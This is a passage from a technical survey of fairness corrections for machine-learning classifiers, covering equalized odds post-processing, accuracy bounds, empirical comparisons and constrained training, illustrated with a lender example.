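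They trained random forests on four datasets and required every type of error to be equally common in both groups. They measured disparity as the average difference between the groups over all types of correct and incorrect prediction, so it is usually smaller than the gap. When they fitted the correction to a whole dataset and evaluated it on the same people, the disparity fell to zero each time. They then fitted it on 80% of the people and applied it to the other 20%, repeating this five times so that everyone was held out once.

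| Dataset | People | Terms | Disparity before | Disparity on held-out people | Accuracy before | Accuracy in sample | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 22,406 | 18 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| Parkinson's disease | 5,875 | 18 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 93% | 91% | 82% |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 18 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 74% | 71% | 61% |
| Obesity | 1,490 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 78% | 73% | 41% |

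The correction worked on the largest dataset, but on the other three it made the predictions less fair and less accurate. The number of people per cell explains much of this difference. Putzel and Lee fitted the correction with an average of about 3,000 people per cell in the bar exam data and about 120 in the obesity data.

Sampling error probably explains only part of the 32-point drop in accuracy between the people used for fitting and new people on the obesity data. Extending the previous section's argument to five outcomes suggests an average drop of at most about nine points with 120 people per cell. Putzel and Lee suspect the small sample or an imbalance between outcomes, but the five parts of the data may also have differed systematically from one another. The experiment is good evidence that a correction can backfire on a small dataset, but the size of the damage may not apply to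 other datasets.

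## What the method costs in accuracy

Putzel and Lee's corrections lost accuracy on small datasets, but even with plenty of data, a corrected model usually makes more errors than the first model did. This loss can come from the fairness constraint itself, from imposing it after training, or from the data the lender withheld from the first model, and each cause has a different remedy.

### Three costs and how to measure them

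The best possible fair rule is usually less accurate than the best rule overall, and no method can avoid this loss. Imposing the fairness constraint after training can reduce accuracy further if the first model has already discarded information that a fair rule needs. Holding out a validation set also reduces accuracy, because the first model could have been trained on those records.

The lender can estimate all three costs by comparing error rates on the test set.

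| Source of the cost | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Withholding data | Error of the first model, minus the error of the same kind of model trained on the training and validation sets together |
| The fairness constraint | Error of the most accurate fair system the lender can build by any method, minus the error of the first model |
| Correcting after training | Error of the two-stage system, minus the error of that most accurate fair system |

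The differences add up to the total loss in accuracy compared with an unconstrained model trained on all the data outside the test set. The candidates for the most accurate fair system should include the two-stage system and models trained under a fairness constraint. They must all have about the same gap, because allowing a larger gap makes it easier to be accurate. In the earlier example where sex predicted repayment for 90% of applicants, the constraint lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. Correcting hard labels lowers it by another 30, while correcting the true probabilities doesn't lower it any further.

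Many of these differences will be small, so the lender should compare the systems on the same applicants. If two systems disagree on 5% of 10,000 test applicants, the 95% margin of error for the difference in their error rates is about 0.4 percentage points.

Withholding data reduces accuracy more when the first model would improve more with extra data. For example, if two points of its error come from having limited data, and that part shrinks with the square root of the sample size, training on 80% of the records instead of all of them adds about a quarter of a point of error.

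The correction can also lose accuracy because the dataset used to fit it is small. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* checks for this with an "oracle" correction fitted on the test set itself. The lender could never deploy the oracle, but its accuracy is an upper limit for the real correction. If the real correction falls far short of that limit, a larger validation set may help.

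*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows that, for many fairness criteria, an outside reviewer can calculate how much the constraint reduces accuracy without building a rival system. The reviewer needs only the distribution of true repayment probabilities in each group. For example, they need to know how many women have a 90% chance of repaying, but not which women they are. The theorem does not cover equalized odds, but the same distributions determine each group's ROC curve under the Bayes-optimal score, and Hardt and colleagues' result then gives the best fair rule. The paper leaves open how best to estimate the distributions.

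### Correcting a model adds at most its gap to its error

Woodworth and colleagues proved a simple limit on the loss from correction, their Lemma 4. If the first model has a gap of α, the best correction with a gap of zero satisfies

error after correction ≤ error before correction + α

The proof moves both groups to the worse of their two rates. Let F be the larger of the two groups' false positive rates and T the smaller of their true positive rates. If the lender could give both groups exactly these rates, the gap would be zero. The first model's rates differ by at most α between the groups, so neither group's false positive rate would rise by more than α, and neither group's true positive rate would fall by more than α. The overall error is the average of the error rates in the four cells, weighted by cell size, so it would also rise by at most α.

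It remains to show that a correction can reach this point or a better one. On the graph of false and true positive rates, (F, T) is never above or to the left of either group's point. If T is at least as large as F, (F, T) is also on or above the diagonal, so it lies inside both groups' quadrilaterals. If T is smaller than F, the lender can ignore the first model and approve everyone with the same probability, between T and F. Both groups then have a false positive rate below F and a true positive rate above T. Woodworth and colleagues consider only models with true positive rates of at least 50% and false positive rates of at most 50%, for which this second case does not arise. The best correction is at least as accurate as the one constructed here, which proves the lemma.

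In the lender example, the first model's false and true positive rates are 0.10 and 0.70 for men and 0.25 and 0.85 for women. The worse rates are F = 0.25, which is the women's, and T = 0.70, which is the men's. To get there, the lender keeps 92.5% of the men's approvals and overturns 17.5% of their refusals. For women, it keeps 81.25% of approvals and overturns 6.25% of refusals. Since half of the applicants repay, the error is

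½ · 0.25 + ½ · 0.30 = 27.5%

The lemma's bound on the error is 20% + 15% = 35%, while the best correction, found earlier, has an error of 23.9%. The bound is loose because it allows for all four cells getting worse by 15 points. Only two do, men who default and women who repay, and they make up half of the applicants. The construction therefore adds 7.5 points to the error, and the best correction adds only 3.9 by choosing a better common point.

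The lemma also holds when the lender corrects a score, because any correction of the hard labels is also a possible correction of the score behind them. The lender can therefore use it to limit the added error before fitting a correction. If the gap is 0.03, removing it will add at most three percentage points of error, apart from sampling error. If the gap is large, the guarantee is weak, which is why Woodworth and colleagues want the first model to be nearly fair already.

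### The accuracy half of the theorem

Lemma 4 compares the finished system with the first model. The accuracy half of Woodworth and colleagues' Theorem 1 compares it with the best fair classifier in the class from which the first model comes. With probability greater than 1 − δ,

error ≤ error of the best fair classifier in the class + C √( (VC + ln(1/δ)) / (nP) )

where n is again the total number of records, P the share of the smallest cell, and C a constant. The argument has four steps:

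1. The best fair classifier in the class very probably passes the fairness constraint on the training set. The first model makes the fewest training errors of all those that pass, so it makes no more of them than the best fair classifier does.
2. Training error can understate true error, by more in a complex class. The first model's true error therefore exceeds the best fair classifier's by at most a term of order √(VC/n).
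3. The first model's gap can also be larger in the population than in training, by a term of order √(VC/(nP)). By Lemma 4, removing that gap costs at most the same amount of error.
4. Fitting the correction on a finite validation set adds a further sampling error, which does not depend on the VC dimension.

The third step is why the size of the smallest cell affects accuracy. If the lender has data on few women who default, the first model may be quite unfair to them without this showing in the training set, and the correction then has more unfairness to remove.

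The square root is the same as in the bound for the first stage alone, and it is again far above 1 for very complex classes. For large networks, then, the theorem guarantees fairness but gives no useful guarantee of accuracy. The lender can still use the test set to measure the finished system's error to within a small margin, however complex the first model is. But it cannot learn from the test set how much better another fair classifier in the same class would have been.

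To bring the excess error down to ε and the gap down to α, the lender needs a number of records proportional to

( VC/ε² + 1/α² ) / P

Model complexity multiplies only the first term. Once the validation set is large enough for the fairness margin the lender wants, additional records are usually more useful in the training set.

The theorem assumes that the first stage finds the classifier with the fewest training errors subject to a fairness constraint. Finding this classifier is computationally intractable for most classes. The theorem gives no guarantee for the common shortcut of correcting an unconstrained model, so experiments are needed to tell whether the shortcut is accurate enough.

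### A comparison of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt tested researchers' long-held assumption that such a simple correction must be less accurate than methods that build fairness into the data or the training. They argue that two errors had distorted earlier comparisons. Earlier researchers usually corrected a model until the gap was zero, while the rival methods left some gap. These researchers also compared methods that used different underlying models, so a better model could be mistaken for a better fairness method.

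Suppose a fairness-trained neural network has an accuracy of 81% and a gap of 0.06, while a corrected boosted-tree model has an accuracy of 79% and a gap of zero. Neither is clearly better, and the network's extra two points of accuracy might come from its training, its larger gap or its architecture. Cruz and Hardt address this with "unprocessing", in which they choose the group thresholds that maximize the accuracy of the fairness-trained network's scores. This shows how accurate the scores can be without a fairness constraint. They can then correct the same scores to any gap, including 0.06. If the corrected network is at least 81% accurate at that gap, a correction could have produced the fair thresholds.

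They used five datasets from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each. A sixth dataset, from a survey of medical expenditure, has about 49,000. The group attribute was race. They analysed each census dataset once with its four largest racial groups and once with only the two largest, which makes 11 settings with the medical data. In each setting they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 methods:

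- four ordinary kinds of model, namely gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression
- eight combinations of these with two methods that change the data, learned fair representations and the correlation remover
- eight combinations with three methods that change the training, exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM

Each of the 50 models had different, randomly chosen settings, so the rival methods had a good chance of reaching their best results. On the census data, Cruz and Hardt trained all the models on 60% of the people and unprocessed them on a validation set. They chose the most accurate model, regardless of fairness, and corrected it at tolerances from zero to its own gap, in steps of 0.01. They compared these corrected versions with all 1,000 original models on a test set.

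In all 11 settings, correcting the single most accurate model matched or beat every alternative at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals. Solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds, while exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. The correction also gave more control over the final gap, which varied widely among models trained under a fairness constraint.

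The most accurate model was always a boosted-tree model, but it was sometimes trained with a fairness method. The table gives the results with four racial groups.

| Prediction task | People | Fairness method used with the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | None |
| Health insurance coverage | 1.1 million | None |
| Commute time | 1.4 million | Correlation remover |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Correlation remover |
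| Change of address | 0.6 million | Grid search |

In three of the five tasks, the best starting point for the correction was a fairness-trained model whose fairness Cruz and Hardt had first undone. They conclude that the fairness method helped in those tasks by producing more accurate scores, possibly because some of these methods use far more computing time. A lender with enough computing power could include a few fairness-trained models among its candidates for the first model and judge them by their accuracy after unprocessing.

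The evidence is weaker than 11 settings might suggest. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five census datasets before any correction, and below 0.01 on two of them, so there was little to correct. On the medical data, the confidence intervals were wide enough that a rival method could have had a real but undetected advantage. Cruz and Hardt also tested only five fairness methods, partly because few others had usable open-source code.

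The study also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by withholding data from training. All the methods trained on the same 60%, but a lender that uses only constrained training doesn't need a validation set for a correction and could train on more. The extra data would probably make little difference with hundreds of thousands of training records, but it might with a few thousand.

Cruz and Hardt think Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples did not appear in their experiments because boosted trees produce scores close to Bayes-optimal. If they are right, the more accurate of two models should remain more accurate after a developer corrects both to the same gap in error rates. This fails in the counterexamples, but it held for the pairs of models that Cruz and Hardt compared on the income data. They suggest that scores may be further from Bayes-optimal on smaller datasets. Their conclusion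 is also limited to tabular data and to differences in error rates.

### Comparisons since then

The older view still appears in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, and *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a result that seems to support it. On the Adult income data, with gender as the group attribute, its training-time penalty gave 83.3% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for an equalized odds correction. The remaining differences in error rates between the groups were similar, at 2.3 and 2.1 points respectively.

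The two systems also differed in AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC was 90.2% with the penalty and 84.4% with the correction. Choosing group thresholds does not change the underlying scores, so either the two methods started from models of different quality or the correction's AUC was computed from its altered outputs. Either way, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting after training. Unprocessing the penalized model and then correcting it would isolate that effect.

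Wilms and Heitz got the opposite result on the same dataset. They trained a plain logistic regression on 5,000 people and tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds, one for each group. For the same difference in approval rates, the best pairs were more accurate than a training-time method that searches directly for good trade-offs. This result calls for caution because they picked the best pairs on the same 40,222 people they used to report the results. The training-time method also had no access to the group attribute, although it had learned from other features to apply different thresholds to the two groups.

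Their theorem explains why this might happen. For any fairness measure that is a single number based on group averages, such as the difference in approval rates or in true positive rates, the best trade-offs always come from applying a fixed threshold for each group to the true probabilities. This holds whether a developer intervenes before, during or after training, so a good training-time method should approximate group thresholds. Equalized odds falls outside the theorem because it constrains two rates at once, and it can require randomization.

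Woodworth and colleagues' full procedure constrains training and then corrects the resulting model. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar combination on two tabular datasets, US census income data and Brazilian school exam results. They trained under an equalized odds constraint until the disparity fell below a limit between 0.10 and 0.20, then applied an attribute-blind correction. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone, though the combination sometimes did slightly better than either. This supports leaving the first model unconstrained by default.

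There is much less evidence for images and text. Zhang and colleagues also tested their methods on CelebA photographs, but they did not compare training-time methods with corrections. *FairLangProc* (2025) compares methods for BERT, a language model from 2018, and finds that changing the data or the training generally works best. However, it measures bias by how strongly the model associates certain words with each gender, and a model can improve on that measure without making its errors more equal. None of these studies tests an equalized odds correction on a classifier built on a large language model. The correction could suit such a classifier, which is expensive to retrain, but only if the classifier's scores rank people well within each group.

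*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares corrections to models trained on synthetic records generated under differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the people in the original data. The equalized odds correction gave consistent results across privacy levels. Reject option classification, which changes only decisions close to the threshold, improved fairness most consistently but moderately reduced accuracy.

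Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification*, also tested reject option classification, on five datasets with demographic parity as the goal. Their own method, which swaps individual decisions until approval rates are close enough, scored better. The score combines accuracy with the difference in approval rates, so the ranking depends on how much accuracy one is willing to give up for a smaller difference.

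A correction can also reduce accuracy without making a model fairer. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied Fairlearn's group thresholds, fitted on the training data, to models from several fields. The thresholds reduced differences in approval rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the difference was above 0.2, but increased them in 3 of the 4 cases where it was below 0.05. Each of the five failures among the large differences disappeared when the author either fitted the thresholds on held-out data or left out very small groups.

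### Who bears the cost

An average loss of accuracy can hide very different effects on different people. In the worked example, among applicants who would repay, the first model refused men more often than women. The correction helped these men but took loans away from some of these women.

In other cases, such as Fairlearn's hospital example, a correction helps nobody in the group that the model serves worse. Suppose a lender has 9,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and half of each group would repay. The first model has learned mostly from men. It approves 90% of the men who would repay and 10% of those who would default. For women, the figures are 80% and 20%. The model makes 900 errors about men and 200 about women, an overall error rate of 11%.

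The best correction with a gap of zero leaves every decision about women unchanged and randomly reverses one in eight decisions about men. It denies loans to another 450 men who would repay and grants them to another 450 who would default. Men now have the same error rates as women, and the overall error rises by nine points to 20%. This increase is close to the maximum of ten points that Lemma 4 allows.

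The philosopher Derek Parfit called the objection that applies here "levelling down". A change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off is hard to see as an improvement, even if it makes people more equal. The gap is zero whether the change helps women or harms men, so we can't tell from the gap which one happened.

An egalitarian can reply that equality is only one of the things that matter, so the corrected rule may be better in terms of equality but worse overall. This defends the principle but gives the lender no reason to use the correction. Another reply is that when loans or jobs are scarce, treating one group worse frees some for another. That can be true in hiring with a fixed number of places, but in this example the lender approves 4,500 men both before and after the correction, so the correction frees no loans for women.

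A stronger reply is that equalized odds gives the lender an incentive to improve its model. Woodworth and colleagues describe it as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker. A lender otherwise has little reason to improve a model that is poor only for a tenth of its applicants. Under the constraint, the model's weakness on women lowers the lender's overall accuracy by nine points, which the lender can recover by collecting better data on women. But this works only if better data exist and the lender is able to wait for them. In the meantime, part of the burden falls on the 450 men who lose their loans.

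Some people conclude that error rates are better as a diagnostic than as a target. Cruz and Hardt mention this position without taking sides. Under it, the lender would treat the ten-point gap as a reason to improve the model, without making its decisions about men worse. Wilms and Heitz describe other principles that could replace strict equality. The maximin principle, associated with John Rawls, judges a rule by how the worst-off group fares. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged groups, and sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum level. If the lender applied maximin to error rates, it would keep the first model as it is, because no correction of these hard labels can bring the women's error below 20%.

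These principles depend on what counts as a benefit, and the rule that satisfies a criterion with the least loss of performance can be perverse. Wilms and Heitz give a synthetic example in which a positive decision helps people with a positive outcome and harms everyone else, as a drug with severe side effects might. The rule that makes the groups' average benefit nearly equal with the smallest loss gives the drug to the people in one group who are least likely to need it.

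A tolerance reduces levelling down while still limiting the gap between groups. With a tolerance of 0.05, the lender in the example would reverse one in sixteen decisions about men, and the overall error would be 15.5% instead of 20%. The lender should also compare each group's true and false positive rates before and after the correction. If the gap has shrunk only because one group's rates got worse, the lender should look for better data or a better first model before deploying the correction.

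## Fairness goals that a ready-made correction does not reach

The lender's correction so far covers a yes-or-no decision, two groups and two error rates. With more outcomes or groups, the same kind of correction still works but needs much more data. Other fairness goals need a different method, and the guarantee changes with the method.

### More outcomes and more groups

Suppose the lender predicts one of three outcomes (repayment on time, late repayment or default) and offers a full loan, a smaller loan or none. Equalized odds then covers every pair of a true outcome y and a prediction j:

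P(Ŷ = j | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = j | Y = y, A = 1), for every y and j

A model can be equally accurate on each outcome for two groups and still treat them unfairly. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) points out that two groups can have the same recall, the share of each true outcome that the model gets right, but very different errors. For instance, the model might recognize 80% of the men and 80% of the women who will pay on time, but predict late repayment for the remaining men and default for the remaining women, so that these men get a smaller loan and these women get none.

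With G groups and K outcomes, a label correction like Putzel and Lee's has G·K·(K − 1) probabilities that can vary freely. The earlier proof still works. In each cell, the corrected rate is a weighted sum of the shares of people to whom the first model assigned each outcome, with weights between 0 and 1. Its error is therefore no larger than the largest error in the share assigned to any set of outcomes. There are 2^K − 2 sets to check in each cell, leaving out the empty set and the full one, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each. At 95% confidence, a margin of g requires this many people in each cell:

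2 ln( G·K·(2^K − 2) / 0.05 ) / g²

For two groups and two outcomes, this is the earlier 10.15/g². The table uses a margin of 0.05.

| Groups | Outcomes | Free numbers in the correction | People per cell | People in all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4,060 | 16,240 |
| 2 | 5 | 40 | 6,960 | 69,600 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 5,350 | 107,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 200 | 8,250 | 412,000 |

The first model's complexity still does not affect how much held-out data the correction needs. Going from 4 free parameters to 200 only doubles the data needed per cell, but there are now 50 cells that each need that much.

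When the first model outputs probabilities, Zhang and colleagues show that the most accurate fair rule adjusts the probability of each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest result. For demographic parity with known groups, the rule adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each combination of outcome and group. In general, the rule has one weight per constraint, so ten groups and five outcomes require 50 weights for demographic parity and 250 for equalized odds.

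To make the weights easier to fit, Zhang and colleagues randomize between outcomes with similar results. A setting τ controls the amount of randomness. If two outcomes have results of 0.50 and 0.45, the rule picks the higher one 99% of the time when τ = 0.01 and 62% of the time when τ = 0.1. A smaller τ preserves more accuracy but loosens their bound on unfairness.

That bound also depends on the first model's accuracy. A lender that knows people's groups can remove this dependence by counting the recorded outcomes in each cell of the validation set. The risk of overfitting then depends on the number of weights, not on how the first model computed its probabilities.

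Other recent methods have the same structure. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the reductions approach to several outcomes, again with one weight per constraint. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) corrects a finished model for demographic parity or equalized odds, and its framework also covers classifiers that may abstain in a limited share of cases. *FedFACT* lets several organizations, such as hospitals, train together without sharing their records, and each can add its own fairness limits. With ten hospitals, two groups and five diagnoses, demographic parity would involve 10 common constraints and 100 local ones, and each hospital would have to estimate its 10 local constraints from its own patients.

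### Equal predictive value

Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome. A loan officer, who doesn't know the outcome yet, may care more about what a decision says about an applicant. Two quantities measure this:

positive predictive value for group a = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a)

false omission rate for group a = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = a)

Equal predictive value requires every group to have the same share of approved people who repay and the same share of refused people who would have repaid.

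This goal conflicts with equalized odds whenever repayment rates differ, except in trivial cases. In the earlier example, 80% of men and 90% of women would repay, and the lender approved 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups. As a result, 92% of approved men and 96% of approved women repay, while 36% of refused men and 56% of refused women would have repaid. A lender therefore has to choose between the two criteria, and the usual correction helps only with equalized odds.

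A score that is calibrated within each group already has equal predictive value, but the property disappears when the lender applies a threshold. Suppose the lender approves everyone above 0.5, and all approved applicants have a score of either 0.9 or 0.7. If half of the approved men and a quarter of the approved women have the higher score, 80% of the approved men repay but only 75% of the approved women do. Approved men and women therefore repay at different rates, even though those with the same score repay at the same rate. In contrast, if a score satisfies equalized odds, any single threshold preserves it.

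Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, worked out the most accurate correction for this criterion when the score takes finitely many values. For any given approval rate, a threshold gives a group the highest positive predictive value and the lowest false omission rate. The lender can bring both closer to the group's overall repayment rate by ignoring the score for some applicants. For example, if a threshold approves half of a group, and 80% of the approved and 40% of the refused would repay, the overall repayment rate is 60%. Deciding a randomly chosen half of the cases by a fair coin changes the two figures to 70% and 50%.

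Both groups must have the same pair of values. The best common pair is at the limit of what is possible for at least one group, and that group usually gets an ordinary threshold. The other group typically gets a rule that makes less use of its scores, so this criterion can also involve levelling down.

The table shows the results of Benger and Ligett's three case studies. A positive outcome means repayment in the FICO credit data, reoffending in COMPAS, and an income above $50,000 in the Californian census data.

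| Data and groups | Positive predictive value before | False omission rate before | Common values after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, white / Black | 91% / 79% | 20% / 13% | 91% and 23% | 88.2% → 86.8% |
| COMPAS, white / Black | 66% / 68% | 33% / 36% | 64% and 33% | 66.3% → 65.6% |
| Income, men / women | 80% / 76% | 17% / 14% | about 78% and 15% | 81.9% → 81.7% |

In the credit data, both values rose in both groups, though the white group's positive predictive value rose only slightly. That can happen only if the rule approves fewer people in each group. The decisions now have the same meaning for both groups, but someone who wants more credit for Black applicants would not welcome this result.

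Only the income study tested the correction on new people. Over 100 random splits, the average difference in positive predictive value between men and women fell from 3.6 to 0.5 percentage points, and the average difference in false omission rate fell from 3.3 to 0.4 points.

The guarantee depends on calibration. If every score is within ε of the true rate for people in that group with that score, each difference between the groups is at most 2ε. The lender can make this guarantee independent of the first model's complexity by sorting held-out people into score bins and replacing each bin's score with the repayment rate observed there. By Hoeffding's inequality, with ten bins for each of two groups, the lender would need about 5,350 people per bin to guarantee differences of at most 0.05. This number is high because the guarantee must cover the worst bin, whereas errors in different bins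 partly cancel out. When Benger and Ligett used only a tenth of their calibration data, the differences typically stayed below one point.

Adding groups makes this criterion harder to satisfy, because there may be no pair of values that every group can reach. With two groups, such as women and men, a lender can always satisfy it trivially by approving every woman and refusing every man, because there are then no refused women or approved men to compare. A lender that uses this criterion should therefore also check approval rates.

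### A larger correction: FRAPPÉ

FRAPPÉ, the method of Ţifrea and colleagues, can pursue any fairness goal for which a developer can write a penalty, including goals for a continuous attribute such as age. It freezes the first model and adds a second, usually much simpler model T to its score:

corrected score = first model's score + T(x)

T can use all of the applicant's features and doesn't need the group attribute at decision time. Training it minimizes

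distance between the corrected and original outputs + λ · fairness penalty

where λ sets the balance between the two. The corrected rule is no longer a derived predictor. Two women with the same original score can get different decisions because, say, only one of them is married. On the Adult income data, T's output was strongly correlated with marital status even among people of the same gender.

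Ţifrea and colleagues justify the method by proving that for certain models, including linear and logistic regression, it gives the same result as training with the penalty from the start. Linear regression shows why. The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the features, so for any other linear model

its squared error = squared error of the least-squares fit + squared distance between the two models' predictions

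The first term on the right is fixed, so minimizing a model's error plus a penalty is the same as minimizing its distance from the original fit plus that penalty. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in experiments a linear T on top of a three-layer network matched the trade-offs of full retraining. Tracing the trade-off curve for MinDiff on the Adult data took 11.7 minutes with the linear T and 85.4 minutes with retraining.

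The researchers also corrected random forests and compared FRAPPÉ with FairProjection, a strong earlier correction. On four datasets, FRAPPÉ reduced the average violation of equalized odds by a further 32% to 53%, while increasing prediction error by no more than 2%. It had a particular advantage over MinDiff training when few records included the group attribute. In that setting, MinDiff overfitted its fairness penalty, and stopping training early enough to prevent this made the predictions worse. FRAPPÉ could fit the first model fully and regularize only the correction.

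The theorem concerns the training objective and does not bound the gap among new people. A lender can get such a bound by fitting T on data that the first model was not trained on. If T is linear, the earlier bound for constrained training applies with the VC dimension of a linear classifier, however complex the frozen model is. This bound is looser than the one for the four-probability correction, and if T is itself a large network, the bound depends on that network's complexity.

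FRAPPÉ does not require fresh data, and its experiments with few group labels used all the training records for both the first model and the distance term. Reusing the records this way doesn't work if the first model has memorized them.

### Letting the validation set steer the training

A correction with a few parameters may not be enough to meet goals that involve many constraints at once or overlapping groups. For such goals, Cotter and colleagues let the second dataset influence the training itself.

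They write the problem as

minimize the expected value of ℓ₀

subject to: the expected value of ℓᵢ is at most 0, for i = 1, …, m

where ℓ₀ is the loss on the main task and m is the number of constraints. For example, ℓ₁ could represent the amount by which women's false negative rate exceeds 110% of the overall rate. Other constraints could require the model to find 95% of the positive cases in each country, or limit how many decisions change when a company replaces an old model.

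The standard approach treats this as a game. One player chooses the model and minimizes a weighted sum of the main loss and the constraint violations. The other chooses the weights and increases them on violated constraints. In effect, the weights are settings like any others that a developer tunes, and developers normally tune settings on a validation set. Cotter and colleagues therefore give the training set to the first player and the validation set to the second:

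model player's cost = training average of λ₀·ℓ₀ + λ₁·ℓ̃₁ + … + λₘ·ℓ̃ₘ

constraint player's gain = validation average of λ₁·ℓ₁ + … + λₘ·ℓₘ

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. If every constraint holds on the validation set, the constraint player does best by putting all the weight on λ₀, which represents the main task and gives the player a gain of zero. If a constraint fails on the validation set, the player gains by moving weight to it. Suppose a lender's model meets its limit in training but exceeds it by four points in validation. The weight on that constraint keeps growing, and the model player has to leave a wider safety margin in training until the limit also holds in validation.

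The losses marked with a tilde are proxies. A false positive rate is a count divided by another count, so a tiny change to the model usually leaves it unchanged. Its gradient is therefore almost always zero and can't guide training. The model player instead uses a smooth function that is never smaller than the true loss, such as the hinge loss. The constraint player doesn't need gradients through the model, so it uses the actual rate. It stops adding weight once the real constraint holds, even if the proxy is still above zero.

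The two players compute their averages on different people and, with proxies, from different functions, so one player's gain is not always the other's loss. Because the game is not zero-sum, the usual theorem that repeated play approaches the constrained optimum doesn't apply. Cotter and colleagues instead require the constraint player to have low swap regret, meaning that it could not have gained much by consistently moving weight from one constraint to another.

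### The algorithm with a guarantee

Their Algorithm 1 begins with a finite grid of weight settings, chosen so that every possible setting is close to one on the grid. It also keeps a square table with a row and a column for each of the m + 1 weights, and all entries start out equal. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the current weights from the table, as the one set of weights that multiplying by the table leaves unchanged.
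2. Round them to the nearest setting on the grid.
3. Find the model with the lowest weighted loss on the training set for the rounded weights. The same setting must always give the same model.
4. Measure that model's constraint violations on the validation set.
5. Increase the table entries that direct weight toward violated constraints, and rescale each column to add up to 1.

After many rounds, the algorithm returns a random mixture of all its models. It picks each model with probability proportional to λ₀ in that model's round, so it rarely picks models from rounds where the constraints had most of the weight.

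The grid limits overfitting. A grid with a point within distance r of every setting needs at most (5/r)^m points. Each point leads to exactly one model, which depends only on the training set, so the list of possible models is fixed before the validation set is used, even though the algorithm never trains most of them. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each model on the list, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

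Let G_val be the largest difference between a constraint's validation average and its true value, over all the models the algorithm finds. With probability at least 1 − δ,

G_val < B √( ( m ln(10B̃/ε) + ln(2m/δ) ) / (2n) )

Here n is the size of the validation set, B is the width of the range of the constraint losses, B̃ is the largest absolute value of any loss, and ε is the precision to which the algorithm solves the game. Apart from a term for the confidence level, the bound is of order √(m ln(1/ε)/n). It is the same whether the model is a short scorecard or a huge network.

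This generality requires more data. Suppose the lender wants true and false positive rates to differ by at most 0.05 in either direction, which makes four constraints. It can treat one person from each cell as a single record, as Cotter and colleagues do for two cells in one of their examples. With B and B̃ both equal to 2, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the game has a margin of 0.12 with 4,060 people per cell. The four-probability correction has a margin of 0.05 with the same data, and the game would need about 23,200 people per cell to match it.

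This bound ensures only that violations in the population are close to those on the validation set. Whether the violations on the validation set are small is a separate question. Let λ̄₀ be the average weight on the main task over all rounds. Then

worst violation ≤ ε/λ̄₀ + G_val

If λ̄₀ is close to zero, the first term can be enormous. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that some model satisfies every proxy constraint with a margin γ to spare. It then guarantees that

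λ̄₀ ≥ ( γ − ρ − 2ε − 2G_train − G_val ) / ( γ + B₀ )

where ρ is the error in solving step 3 and B₀ is the range of the main loss. G_train is the equivalent of G_val for the training set, and it covers every model in the class, so the first model's complexity comes back in. For a very flexible class, the known bounds on G_train may exceed any possible margin, and the inequality then says nothing.

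The inequality is weak even in good conditions. With γ = 0.1, ε = 0.005, G_train and G_val both 0.01, ρ = 0 and B₀ = 1, it guarantees only that λ̄₀ is at least 0.055, which allows a violation of 0.09 plus G_val. But the lender can read the actual λ̄₀ from the training run, and if it is 0.5, the 0.09 falls to 0.01. The lender also needs a positive tolerance. If it requires the women's rate to be neither higher nor lower than the men's, no model can satisfy both constraints with any margin.

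Step 3 is unrealistic for most models because it requires finding the best model in the class almost exactly. Algorithm 2 replaces this step with gradient descent, but only for strongly convex losses, such as that of a linear model with a squared penalty on its coefficients. With these losses, similar weights lead to similar models, so the proof can still use a grid even though the algorithm does not.

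### What the experiments found

For their experiments, Cotter and colleagues used two simpler algorithms that update the model and the weights at the same time. Neither has the guarantee, because the grid argument fails: the final model depends on the whole history of the weights, and the validation set has influenced every step. Algorithm 3 uses the game described above. Algorithm 4 is closer to the standard approach, with no separate weight on the main task. In both cases, a linear program chooses the final mixture from 100 saved versions of the model, and the mixture needs at most m + 1 of them.

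The first test used simulated data designed to cause overfitting, with 1,000 points and 1,000 features, and required models to find at least 97% of the positives. With two datasets, the models consistently came closer to meeting this requirement on new data but were slightly less accurate. The benefit was largest for a network with 100 hidden units and smallest for a linear model.

The second test was the earlier sections' comparison on four real datasets, in which the two-dataset version gave each player half of the training data. The table adds error rates and results for Algorithm 4, all measured on test data. "None" means the worst constraint still held on average.

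| Dataset | Algorithm | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets | Worst violation, one dataset | Worst violation, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3 | 35.3% | 37.8% | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |
| COMPAS | 4 | 34.9% | 37.8% | 2.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Adult | 3 | 15.6% | 16.9% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Adult | 4 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
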